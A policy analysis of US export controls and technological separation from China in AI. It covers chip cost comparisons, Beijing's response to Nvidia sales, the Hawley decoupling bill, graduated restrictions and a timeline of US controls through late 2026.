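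### What a switch to Chinese chips costs

Suppose a Chinese developer needs the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia B300s, the strongest Blackwell chips. It could rent them in Malaysia, if BIS licenses the deal, or use Huawei's 950DT in China. Cloud companies have to recover the price of their chips from customers, so purchase prices are a rough guide to rental prices.

Huawei's 950DT costs almost as much as the B300 but is much slower. Epoch AI puts the B300's price at about $40,000, and Huawei raised the 950DT's price in September to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar). The B300 performs 13,500 trillion four-bit operations per second, against 2,000 trillion for the 950DT, and about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, against 1,000 trillion. It also reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, twice as fast as the 950DT.

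| What limits the job | 950DTs that match 1,000 B300s | Cost of the 950DTs | Compared with $40 million for the B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit arithmetic | 6,750 | $252 million | 6.3 times |
| Eight-bit arithmetic | 4,500 | $168 million | 4.2 times |
| Memory speed | 2,000 | $75 million | 1.9 times |

Training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely with eight-bit numbers. If the chips last four years, a similar job would cost about $42 million a year on Huawei's chips and $10 million on Nvidia's. Inference, or running a trained model, often depends more on memory speed, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller there, which helps explain why DeepSeek wants to use its Huawei Ascend chips for inference.

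The result depends heavily on Huawei's price. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000 for a 950DT, which gave the two chips the same memory speed per dollar, but Huawei then raised its price, so the 950DT now offers less. The comparison leaves out servers, electricity and software quality, which would mostly favour the Nvidia option, which uses fewer chips. It also assumes that the developer can get thousands of 950DTs.

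### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Few developers would pay four times as much for Chinese chips if they could legally use American ones, and the case for continuing to sell American chips to China starts from that preference. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but returned on 23 November, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang joins the Tsinghua University advisory board chaired by Tim Cook* summarises his long-standing argument that ceding the Chinese market to Huawei is a strategic error.

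A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing its software for CUDA, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers, less money for its next chip and less feedback on its CANN software. If Washington stops the sales, the company has to learn CANN, and after a few years it has little reason to switch back. Geopolitechs described such an outcome in 2025, in which Chinese developers are locked into domestic platforms and the industry's "de-Nvidia-fication" is complete. David Sacks, then at the White House, argued in July 2025 that selling older American chips would deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it could use to grow and compete abroad.

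Nvidia profits if Washington accepts this argument, but some of the evidence supports it. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports Xu's view that the controls forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei, according to a CNBC report on Ubirata Online. Yet when licensed H200s became available, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in a single quarter. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter. Chinese firms are "still heavily dependent" on Nvidia's best chips, a researcher in Singapore said in a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

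Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. His report, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, draws on Chinese policy documents and the sales of companies that make chipmaking equipment. One of its main conclusions, as summarised in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024), is that no American policy, not even lifting the controls, would persuade China to stop removing American technology from its equipment industry. On this view, Washington gains nothing by holding back and should make China's effort as expensive as possible.

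Allen's conclusion is more convincing for equipment than for AI software. Beijing can direct a few equipment makers and the factories that buy from them, but thousands of software teams choose their own tools, and most choose whatever works. If Chinese companies prefer foreign products, that can slow the move to self-reliance even when the government wants it.

The period from late 2022 to October 2023 offers a partial test. Nvidia could still sell China chips whose ability to train models BIS later called "nearly comparable" (CSIS, 2025). Huawei and SMIC brought out their 7-nanometre processor during that period. Nvidia's sales didn't stop the Chinese effort, but nobody knows whether it would have gone faster without them.

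### How Beijing treats American chips

Beijing wanted its own chips long before Washington first restricted AI chips in 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in the industry. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set a target of 70 per cent domestic supply of core components and materials within ten years. SemiAnalysis notes that the memory-chip maker CXMT dates from 2016. Huawei released CANN, the software layer for its AI chips, in 2018. The United States had briefly cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts earlier that year, so Huawei had some warning.

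These plans brought Chinese chipmakers few customers. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Beijing was already pursuing its goal before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers buyers who had preferred Nvidia.

Beijing's conduct after Washington reopened chip sales is better evidence of its priorities. In July 2025, the United States agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators soon questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip, then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting. Supporters of selling chips to keep China dependent have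 to argue for it in public, where Beijing can hear them, and this weakens their case. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

The H200 met similar resistance. Days before Trump approved its sale in December 2025, Huang said he was unsure whether China would accept it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Later that month, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Briefly's *Nvidia H200 back on in China, production ramping* reported that by March 2026 Nvidia had orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting production. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* noted that Nvidia had still not delivered any of the chips.

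Beijing eventually let companies buy H200s if they kept most of them outside the mainland. This let Chinese developers train on American chips while mainland data centres remained a market for Huawei and Cambricon. If about 600,000 H200s were really stuck in Hong Kong, Beijing was holding back a large amount of computing power during a shortage to protect domestic suppliers, roughly two-thirds as much as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

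Beijing may also have feared hidden tracking, which could explain why it wanted the chips outside the mainland, and it may have held up the shipments to gain something in trade talks. The evidence doesn't establish which motive mattered most, but it does show that American sales can't make China more dependent than Beijing allows, since Beijing can cut them off whenever Chinese chips are good enough or plentiful enough.

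### More customers, the same memory

Chinese chipmakers had more orders than they could fill even before the November rule on rented computing power. The indicated price of the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to TrendForce. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, reportedly sent ByteDance chips it had meant to keep for itself. According to research on CFi.CN, production capacity rather than demand is the main limit on supplies of the 950DT.

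When a chipmaker has sold out, further restrictions on its foreign competitors mostly change who gets its chips and how much they pay. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese firms rented the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire output for the year at about 880,000 H100 equivalents, so Huawei could not replace the rented chips even if every existing customer gave up its order. DeepSeek's planned data centre alone would need half of the 320,000 950DT chips that Huawei is likely to make this year.

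The shortage also weakens the case for selling chips to China. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent takes no business from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. American sales would reduce Huawei's output only once Huawei could make more chips than Chinese customers wanted to buy, which seems unlikely before 2028. By then the H200 will be too old to compete with the chips Huawei plans to sell. For the next few years, American sales can slow Huawei mainly by keeping prices down and keeping programmers on CUDA.

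Higher prices may still help Huawei expand later. If it sold 320,000 950DTs at the new price, it would receive $2 billion to $4 billion more than at the old one. Some of that would go to memory dealers, because HBM bought on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay. The rest could pay for engineers and factories, but a new factory takes years to build and equip.

Unlike limits on chips or models, the controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit what Chinese chipmakers can produce. When Washington tightened its rules on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2023, Rhodium Group called the package a bet that time and innovation would favour the United States even as China tried to replace American technology faster. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the bet has worked so far in lithography, and that the memory controls added in December 2024 are also holding down Chinese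 output. The bet may look worse after 2030, when Huawei plans to stack layers of processing circuits in its Ascend chips. This would let it fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography, and export controls do not cover most of the machines for joining the layers.

### Where the evidence is thin

No one can observe what China's industry would look like today without the controls. Chinese investment in chips has risen since 2022, but it was already rising under plans from 2014 and 2015, and advocates on both sides can cite the same growth as support. Most production figures are also outsiders' estimates. Neither Huawei nor CXMT publishes how many working AI chips or HBM stacks it makes.

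CXMT's output of usable high-bandwidth memory would be the most useful single figure for answering this question. If it grew much faster than Epoch AI expects, Chinese chipmakers could respond to extra demand by making more chips within months, and limits on rented compute would speed up Chinese production much more.

Huawei's and Cambricon's order books would provide a direct test of the dependence argument. Nvidia's H200s were reaching Chinese buyers in the quarter to October 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. If the two Chinese companies had customers waiting both before and after shipments stopped, American sales were not taking business from them. Huang would have a much better case if they had unsold stock while H200s were arriving and none afterward.

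For software, the useful measure is the number of large models that Chinese laboratories other than Huawei train entirely on domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent could publish their counts without revealing much else. If the number rose in 2027 at firms that had lost their rented chips, but not at firms that had kept theirs, that would be strong evidence that the restrictions caused the rise.

### How each option would affect indigenisation

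Indigenisation means China replacing foreign parts of its AI stack with domestic ones. The main options affect it by changing demand for Chinese products and China's capacity to make them.

| Option | Demand for Chinese technology | Capacity to supply it | Likely effect by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rented compute | Rises, because training abroad becomes harder | No direct change, since memory still limits output | Better software, few extra chips |
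| Ban on access to closed US models | Rises slightly, because good Chinese models exist already | No change for chips; models may improve more slowly without distillation | Small |
| Graded chip sales | Falls, but only as far as Beijing lets firms buy | No direct change | Slightly slower progress in software, more computing power for China |
| Full separation | Rises at every layer | Falls only if US allies also stop selling tools and parts | Strongest push, but slow results |

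Limits on rented compute push laboratories like Moonshot to try training leading models on CANN, which has lacked such users. A high threshold softens this effect because a firm that can still rent a few hundred Nvidia chips will keep some of its research on CUDA, while a complete ban would force it to move everything.

A ban on American models would probably do the least to speed up China's effort. If ByteDance moved the entire $1 billion or so it spends with Microsoft each year to Alibaba, Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue would rise by less than 3 per cent from its current annual rate. A narrower limit that exempted ordinary businesses would redirect even less money, and could still restrict the distillation that helps Chinese laboratories improve their models.

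Graded chip sales can slow China's effort to build its own AI stack only if Chinese companies are free to buy the chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 plus the 25 per cent tariff, an H200 would cost about $31,000. Huawei's 950DT costs $37,300 and is half as fast at eight-bit arithmetic. Most buyers would choose the H200, which is why Beijing restricts it. The sales would still earn money for Nvidia and the US government. That revenue is a commercial reason to allow the sales, but it is not evidence that they hold Huawei back.

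Washington can combine any of the first three options with tighter controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which have more effect on how many chips China can make. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, lists several bills that would together widen controls on tools, chips and remote access. Tool controls are the most likely of these to reduce China's chip output, though they also give Chinese toolmakers more customers.

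Full separation would convince any Chinese companies still in doubt that they can't rely on American technology, but it wouldn't necessarily cut them off from the foreign equipment they need. Many of the machines for stacking chips come from Europe and Japan. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of the most important ones, earned about 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025. If Washington acted alone, Besi could keep selling to Huawei's suppliers.

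## Should the United States separate the two ecosystems completely instead?

Advocates of a complete break expect Beijing to replace American technology whatever Washington does, so they do not worry that a break would speed up China's effort to build its own AI stack. They want Americans to stop helping in the meantime. They argue that Chinese firms get around partial limits, that commercial AI also serves the Chinese military, and that every exception creates a lobby for the next one. These arguments are strong for advanced chips and the machines that make them, but much weaker for joint research and Chinese open-weight models, where a ban would do Americans considerable harm and deny the Chinese military very little.

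### The case for full separation

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the broadest proposal in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 had caused a fall in American technology stocks. He argued that "every dollar and gig of data" flowing into Chinese AI would ultimately be used against the United States (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

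The fullest argument for complete separation is *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a late 2025 paper from American Compass, a conservative think tank. It starts with military-civil fusion, a policy under which the Chinese government draws on private firms and universities, often without their knowledge, to build up its armed forces. Software that plans a retailer's deliveries can also plan an army's supplies, and the People's Liberation Army reportedly asked for Nvidia's H20 chips several times in 2025. American Compass therefore considers the distinction between civilian and military buyers "effectively meaningless". In November 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, alleged that Washington had approved exports of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, including some to companies with reported military connections,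 according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

American Compass also points to solar panels, batteries and telecoms equipment. It argues that in each industry, Western companies entered the Chinese market hoping for lasting sales, Chinese firms learned their technology, and the Western companies lost first the Chinese market and then much of the world market. By this argument, selling chips to keep China dependent only supplies it until it can do without them.

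The argument about leaks rests partly on smuggling. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow, cites a middle estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Other leaks are legal. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Listed companies could then buy through unlisted subsidiaries again.

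Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, lobbied Congress in September 2026 to keep a chip-tracking requirement out of the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Washington had already relicensed Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China in July 2025 and approved the much stronger H200 five months later. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang in November, it said it had heard from "senior levels of the United States government". American Compass accepts that selling to China may be rational for a chipmaker, but the chipmaker does not bear the damage to national security.

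But a ban creates a lobby too, as the quick reversal of the H20 ban suggests. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a licensing policy, so advocates of separation have good reason to prefer legislation.

Many of the politicians and companies that use these arguments don't want full separation. American Compass would ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, as well as remote access to the chips, but its recommendations do not cover joint research or Chinese open-weight models. Banks says that in a war you do not give the enemy "your best weapons and technologies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which leaves room to sell less advanced ones. In industry, Anthropic is the best-known supporter of strict chip limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes its chief executive's lobbying in Congress, where one bill under discussion would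 ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, reaches every layer of the AI stack. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, starting 180 days after it becomes law. The bans would cover anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI, including hard drives and operating systems. Gupta and Reddie (2025) point out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill's definition of AI takes in practically all software, because it includes any automated process that uses computation to collect data or interact with people.

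Even this bill has gaps.

| Link | What the bill would ban | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exports to China | Exports to Chinese firms' subsidiaries elsewhere |
| Rented compute | Exports of cloud computing services to China | Chips that foreign companies rent out in other countries |
| Closed US models | Exports to China | Possibly access, because the bill keeps the existing legal definition of an export |
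| Chinese open-weight models | Imports | Copies already in the United States |
| Research and staff | AI research in China, or with Chinese organisations and their employees | Hiring Chinese citizens who have no Chinese employer |
| Investment | Stakes in AI companies involved in military-civil fusion, surveillance or human rights abuses | Stakes in other Chinese AI companies |

A Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia from a Singapore company would lose more under the November 2026 rule than under Hawley's bill. The Treasury's proposed ban on investment in Chinese AI developers is also broader than the one in Hawley's bill.

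An organisation that broke the bill's research ban could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Either would also lose its federal contracts, grants and licences and get no federal financial assistance for five years. Breaking the trade bans, for example by downloading DeepSeek's R1, could mean up to 20 years in prison, according to TechInformed (2025). The bill also adds the research offences to the "aggravated felonies" for which the United States can deport immigrants, so a Chinese scientist with permanent residence could be deported for writing an AI paper with a former colleague at a Beijing university.

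Congress has not taken up the bill. PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, where it went after Hawley introduced it. It will expire when this Congress ends in January.

The SIRA Act, which members of Congress introduced in May, seems to be the closest successor of 2026. It would stop American researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals, even on writing a paper or supervising a student, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. A proposed government rule would also sharply restrict federally funded research with China. Critics in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), from the state outlet China Daily, warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two scientific communities.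 In August two senators took up separate parts of the problem with four bills on export controls, espionage and monitoring of China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

### The case for graduated restrictions

In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul (2026), a former US ambassador to Russia, calls for "selective, not total" decoupling. He would withhold the most sophisticated AI chips from China and stop research collaboration that helps the Chinese military, but keep other trade and some contact between researchers. One of his reasons is that Chinese leaders have more to lose from invading Taiwan while their economy depends on trade with the rest of the world. He also doubts that a full break would succeed, because the United States and its allies could not isolate Russia's much smaller economy after 2022. A failed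 attempt against China, he argues, would make Washington look weak.

Limiting only a few products also lets officials concentrate on the uses that matter most. Feith shares many of the separatists' fears, but he recommends separate bills, each covering one route, such as smuggling, rented compute, chipmaking tools or distillation. His list includes no ban on joint research or Chinese open-weight models, so it is a strict but graduated policy by the definition used here.

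Full separation would require far more of allies than narrow limits would. The Dutch government has already objected to the MATCH Act, which would put US controls on foreign chip toolmakers if their governments did not adopt similar ones. According to American Compass, China accounted for 70 per cent of the Dutch company ASML's 2024 sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older kind that SMIC uses. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a Global Times article citing Reuters, said Washington was preparing in August to tell dozens of governments that they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. McFaul expects developing countries to ignore such demands if Chinese models are cheaper and the United States has no alternative to offer.

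Washington can also tighten a graduated limit or trade it away. Supporters see this flexibility as useful in talks with Beijing. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, sees it as a danger and accused Trump in September of having "negotiated away our export controls". Shelving the rule on subsidiaries fits both views, because it may have averted Chinese retaliation but reopened an easy way around the Entity List.

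Few critics of trade with China reject partial limits in practice. On 16 November John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the new rule on rented compute "an important step", although the rule still lets Chinese firms rent hundreds of H100s without a licence (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Two days later he objected to reported talks between Microsoft and ByteDance about cloud services and OpenAI's models, saying American companies should not be "playing both sides" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

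### What full separation would cost

Full separation would cost US companies sales in China. Nvidia's licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or nearly $10 billion at an annual rate. But Nvidia has since stopped those shipments, and earlier in 2026 Chinese sales of its H200 chip were less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, Roll Call reported. Microsoft would lose a ByteDance account worth more than $1 billion a year, along with its other Chinese customers. The companies' shareholders would bear these losses, though perhaps not for long. American Compass argues that AI chips are scarce enough for a chipmaker to sell them elsewhere, and Microsoft could probably find other users for its servers. McFaul warns of more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade, but that figure is for separating the two economies as a whole, not just their AI industries.

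Full separation would require American companies to replace the Chinese open-weight models they use. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. In a joint report with Moolenaar's committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found such use widespread but hard to track, and saw no American open-weight model that competed on both price and performance.

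Companies that switched from Chinese to American models might lose little quality. On Raschka's December figures, replacing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo would set a company back by about three months of progress. The price difference and the work of switching could matter more. The House report compares the problem with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Replacing software doesn't require engineers to climb radio masts, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains a renamed Chinese model. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans want Trump to back cheap American models. That would reduce the cost of switching whether or not the government bans Chinese ones.

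Full separation would cut off new recruits from China, though it would not necessarily expel researchers already in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Gupta and Reddie add that Hawley's bill leaves unclear whether Chinese students could work in American laboratories, since they might later go home. American universities and AI companies would lose staff, and researchers would lose jobs or contact with colleagues. Some of them would presumably work for Chinese laboratories instead.

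Gupta and Reddie report that 19 per cent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. Both percentages count the same joint papers, and they differ because China publishes about 1.9 times as many papers. They therefore don't support Gupta and Reddie's inference that Americans seek out collaboration more often. A ban on joint papers would, however, affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research. Many of the papers would still appear without the foreign co-author, so the United States would lose less than 19 per cent of its AI publications.

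Code is harder to divide. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch and other open-source tools that most American AI developers use, and a ban on Chinese imports would require companies to find those contributions. Small firms and university groups would struggle most because they lack the resources to check where all their code came from. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can restrict the flow of hardware, but that software crosses borders too easily to be fully separated.

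Losing contact on AI safety could be the most harmful effect of full separation, though nobody has estimated the harm, and people in both countries would bear it. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An American import ban would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against an American hospital, so the US government has an interest in what Chinese developers test before they release a model.

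In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) argues that the two governments can cooperate on such risks without trusting each other. MacCarthy suggests they start by exchanging information about risks and ways to assess them. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) also see plenty to discuss, although neither country is ready to slow down. In September, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

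Official talks could survive full separation, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while trading very little. Contact between scientists is more vulnerable, because Hawley's bill has no exception for safety research. An American academic who sent a Beijing university an unpublished test for dangerous abilities in AI models could face a $1 million fine.

China could retaliate against a complete separation. American Compass notes that China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and has used its control of critical minerals as a political weapon. Retaliation could hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI, both in the United States and in allied countries.

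### Where the two sides really disagree

Many people in Washington say that some technological separation from China is necessary, but not so much that it harms American interests. Bateman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2022, called this view "exactly right" but "pretty vague". How far the separation should go depends mainly on three judgements.

The answer depends partly on how soon AI will become militarily decisive. American Compass notes that the PLA wants to show significant progress with AI by 2027 and to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035. If AI could decide a war within two or three years, delaying China by even a few months would matter a great deal, and the slow damage that separation would do to American research would matter less. But only some parts of full separation would work that quickly. On Rhodium Group's figures, strict limits on compute could leave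 Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less in 2027, whereas a ban on joint papers would take years to have much effect. Short timelines are therefore a good argument for strict controls on compute, which Washington can impose without breaking the other links between the two ecosystems.

Longer timelines weaken the case for a complete break, because its costs add up while China develops its own supply. CEPA, a think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI capability regardless, "probably within a handful of years". The Internet Governance Project (2025) doubts that the two countries are in a race with a single winner. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. If so, a six-month lead may never be decisive. However, American laboratories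 are aiming for artificial general intelligence, and Beijing could decide to do the same.

The second judgement is how much leakage to tolerate. Almost none is tolerable for the weights of a model that can design weapons, since one stolen copy can be enough. Compute is different because its value depends on the amount. If Nvidia's licensed sales continued for a full year at the rate of the quarter to October, they would come to about 380,000 H200s at $25,000 each. That is about 8 per cent of the compute that the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese firms could use in 2026, against 22 per cent from smuggled chips, which are already illegal. A ban on legal sales would remove the smaller flow and give some of those buyers a reason to turn to smugglers. It would make enforcement simpler, because investigators who found a newly delivered American AI chip in China would not have to check whether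 it was licensed. But they would still have to find it, and Washington could hire more inspectors under either policy.

The third is whether anyone can tell civilian and military users apart. American Compass is largely right that chip sellers can't. Nvidia says the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, but the company has little control over them after delivery. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA bought servers from the American company Super Micro, although both universities were on the Entity List.

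The developer of a hosted model can at least block dangerous requests. A supermarket's translated product descriptions would be of little use to the Chinese military even if the state owned the supermarket. The distinction between civilian and military users hardly matters for published research, because Chinese officers can read a paper whether or not an American helped write it. Joint work can also pass on unpublished know-how, which justifies keeping American researchers away from laboratories with military ties, but not from every Chinese university.

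The military argument does not apply to American use of Chinese open-weight models, because that technology is coming into the United States and banning it would not deprive the PLA of any chips or models. Washington may have other reasons to restrict these models, such as hidden security flaws or the risk of depending on Beijing.

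## Do partial limits stay partial?

Even if graduated restrictions are the better policy, they may not last. Each limit gives the other government a reason to protect itself, and its response can then justify the next limit. American controls now cover more of the AI stack than they did in 2022, which partly supports this worry. But the controls have not become steadily harsher, and both governments have held back measures that would have upset their trade talks. By early December 2026, Washington had not banned private use of Chinese models, and Beijing had threatened to retaliate for the November rule on rented compute but had not said how.

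### Four years of US controls

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider chip limits, which catch the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; start of investment screening | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
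| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise of H20 licences | Looser |
| September 2025 | Entity List restrictions for companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspension of that ownership rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmation that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need chip licences | Tighter |
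| June 2026 | Order cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models for 18 days | Tighter, then looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for large amounts of rented compute and for chips sent to five countries | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Entity List additions, including Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary | Tighter |

Nine of these steps tightened the controls and four loosened them. The first five all tightened them, four of the next five loosened them, and Washington has mostly tightened them again since May 2026.

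The limit on chip sales to China tightened, then loosened almost to its 2023 level. The H200, which BIS has been willing to license since January 2026, has the same total processing performance as the H800, which China could buy freely until October 2023. Between those dates, the best chip on offer was the much weaker H20. Nvidia's best chips have improved a lot since 2023, so the same limit now leaves Chinese buyers further behind.

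The range of things the controls cover has grown more steadily. The 2022 rules covered chips and the tools to make them. Washington has since added memory, investment and rented compute, and has dropped only the control on model weights, which it never enforced. But the controls have not become stricter in every area they cover. Fourteen steps under two presidents are too few to show where the controls will go next, particularly as Trump has both tightened and loosened them.

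### American limits on Chinese models

Restrictions on Chinese models in the United States began with government devices. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, New York and Virginia followed Texas in banning DeepSeek from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Private companies' use of Chinese models was harder to restrict, because many companies liked them. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Commerce officials also drafted rules against Chinese open-source models under the department's supply-chain powers. Other officials considered public warnings about security and an executive order that would have made American companies liable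 if hackers compromised a Chinese model they hosted. Colleagues who worried about the effect on innovation blocked all of these ideas.

By July 2026 several of those colleagues had left the government. Officials now preferred to discourage Chinese models through procurement rules, security warnings and threats of Entity List action, an approach one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if their customers lost a cheaper alternative. The security concerns may still be valid, but this commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence about particular models.

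The main measure that followed was the October order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The order covers 102 agencies, but there was no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in their working systems, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It does not cover other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba. A month before the order, Reuters had found a US government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

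*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that in November the administration was considering a milder measure for private companies. It would require those that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. One such company is Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped the requirement would discourage companies from using Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it runs "only a limited number" of Chinese models, all through American service providers. Reuters's parent company, Thomson Reuters, also uses a retrained version of Qwen on its own systems.

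A disclosure rule would leave Chinese models legal, but it could reduce their use if customers dislike what companies disclose. So far there is little sign that use is falling. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they may not be typical of American companies.

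### Would the Entity List stop Americans using Chinese models?

In 2025, a US government committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials had flagged the companies as national security risks, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), so the proposed listings were not penalties for distillation.

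Separately, in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. By 20 November it had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI developers, AsiaOne reported. Three days later it added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), but officials cited the risk of chip diversion.

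*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says an Entity List designation would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. That probably overstates the effect of a listing. The list restricts what others may send to a company, and downloading the company's model sends it nothing. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its models. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company at all, though the legal exemption for informational materials might protect downloads.

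| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on state government devices | In force in some states since early 2025 |
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | Ordered in October 2026 |
| Government warnings | Advisory on distillation issued in September 2026 |
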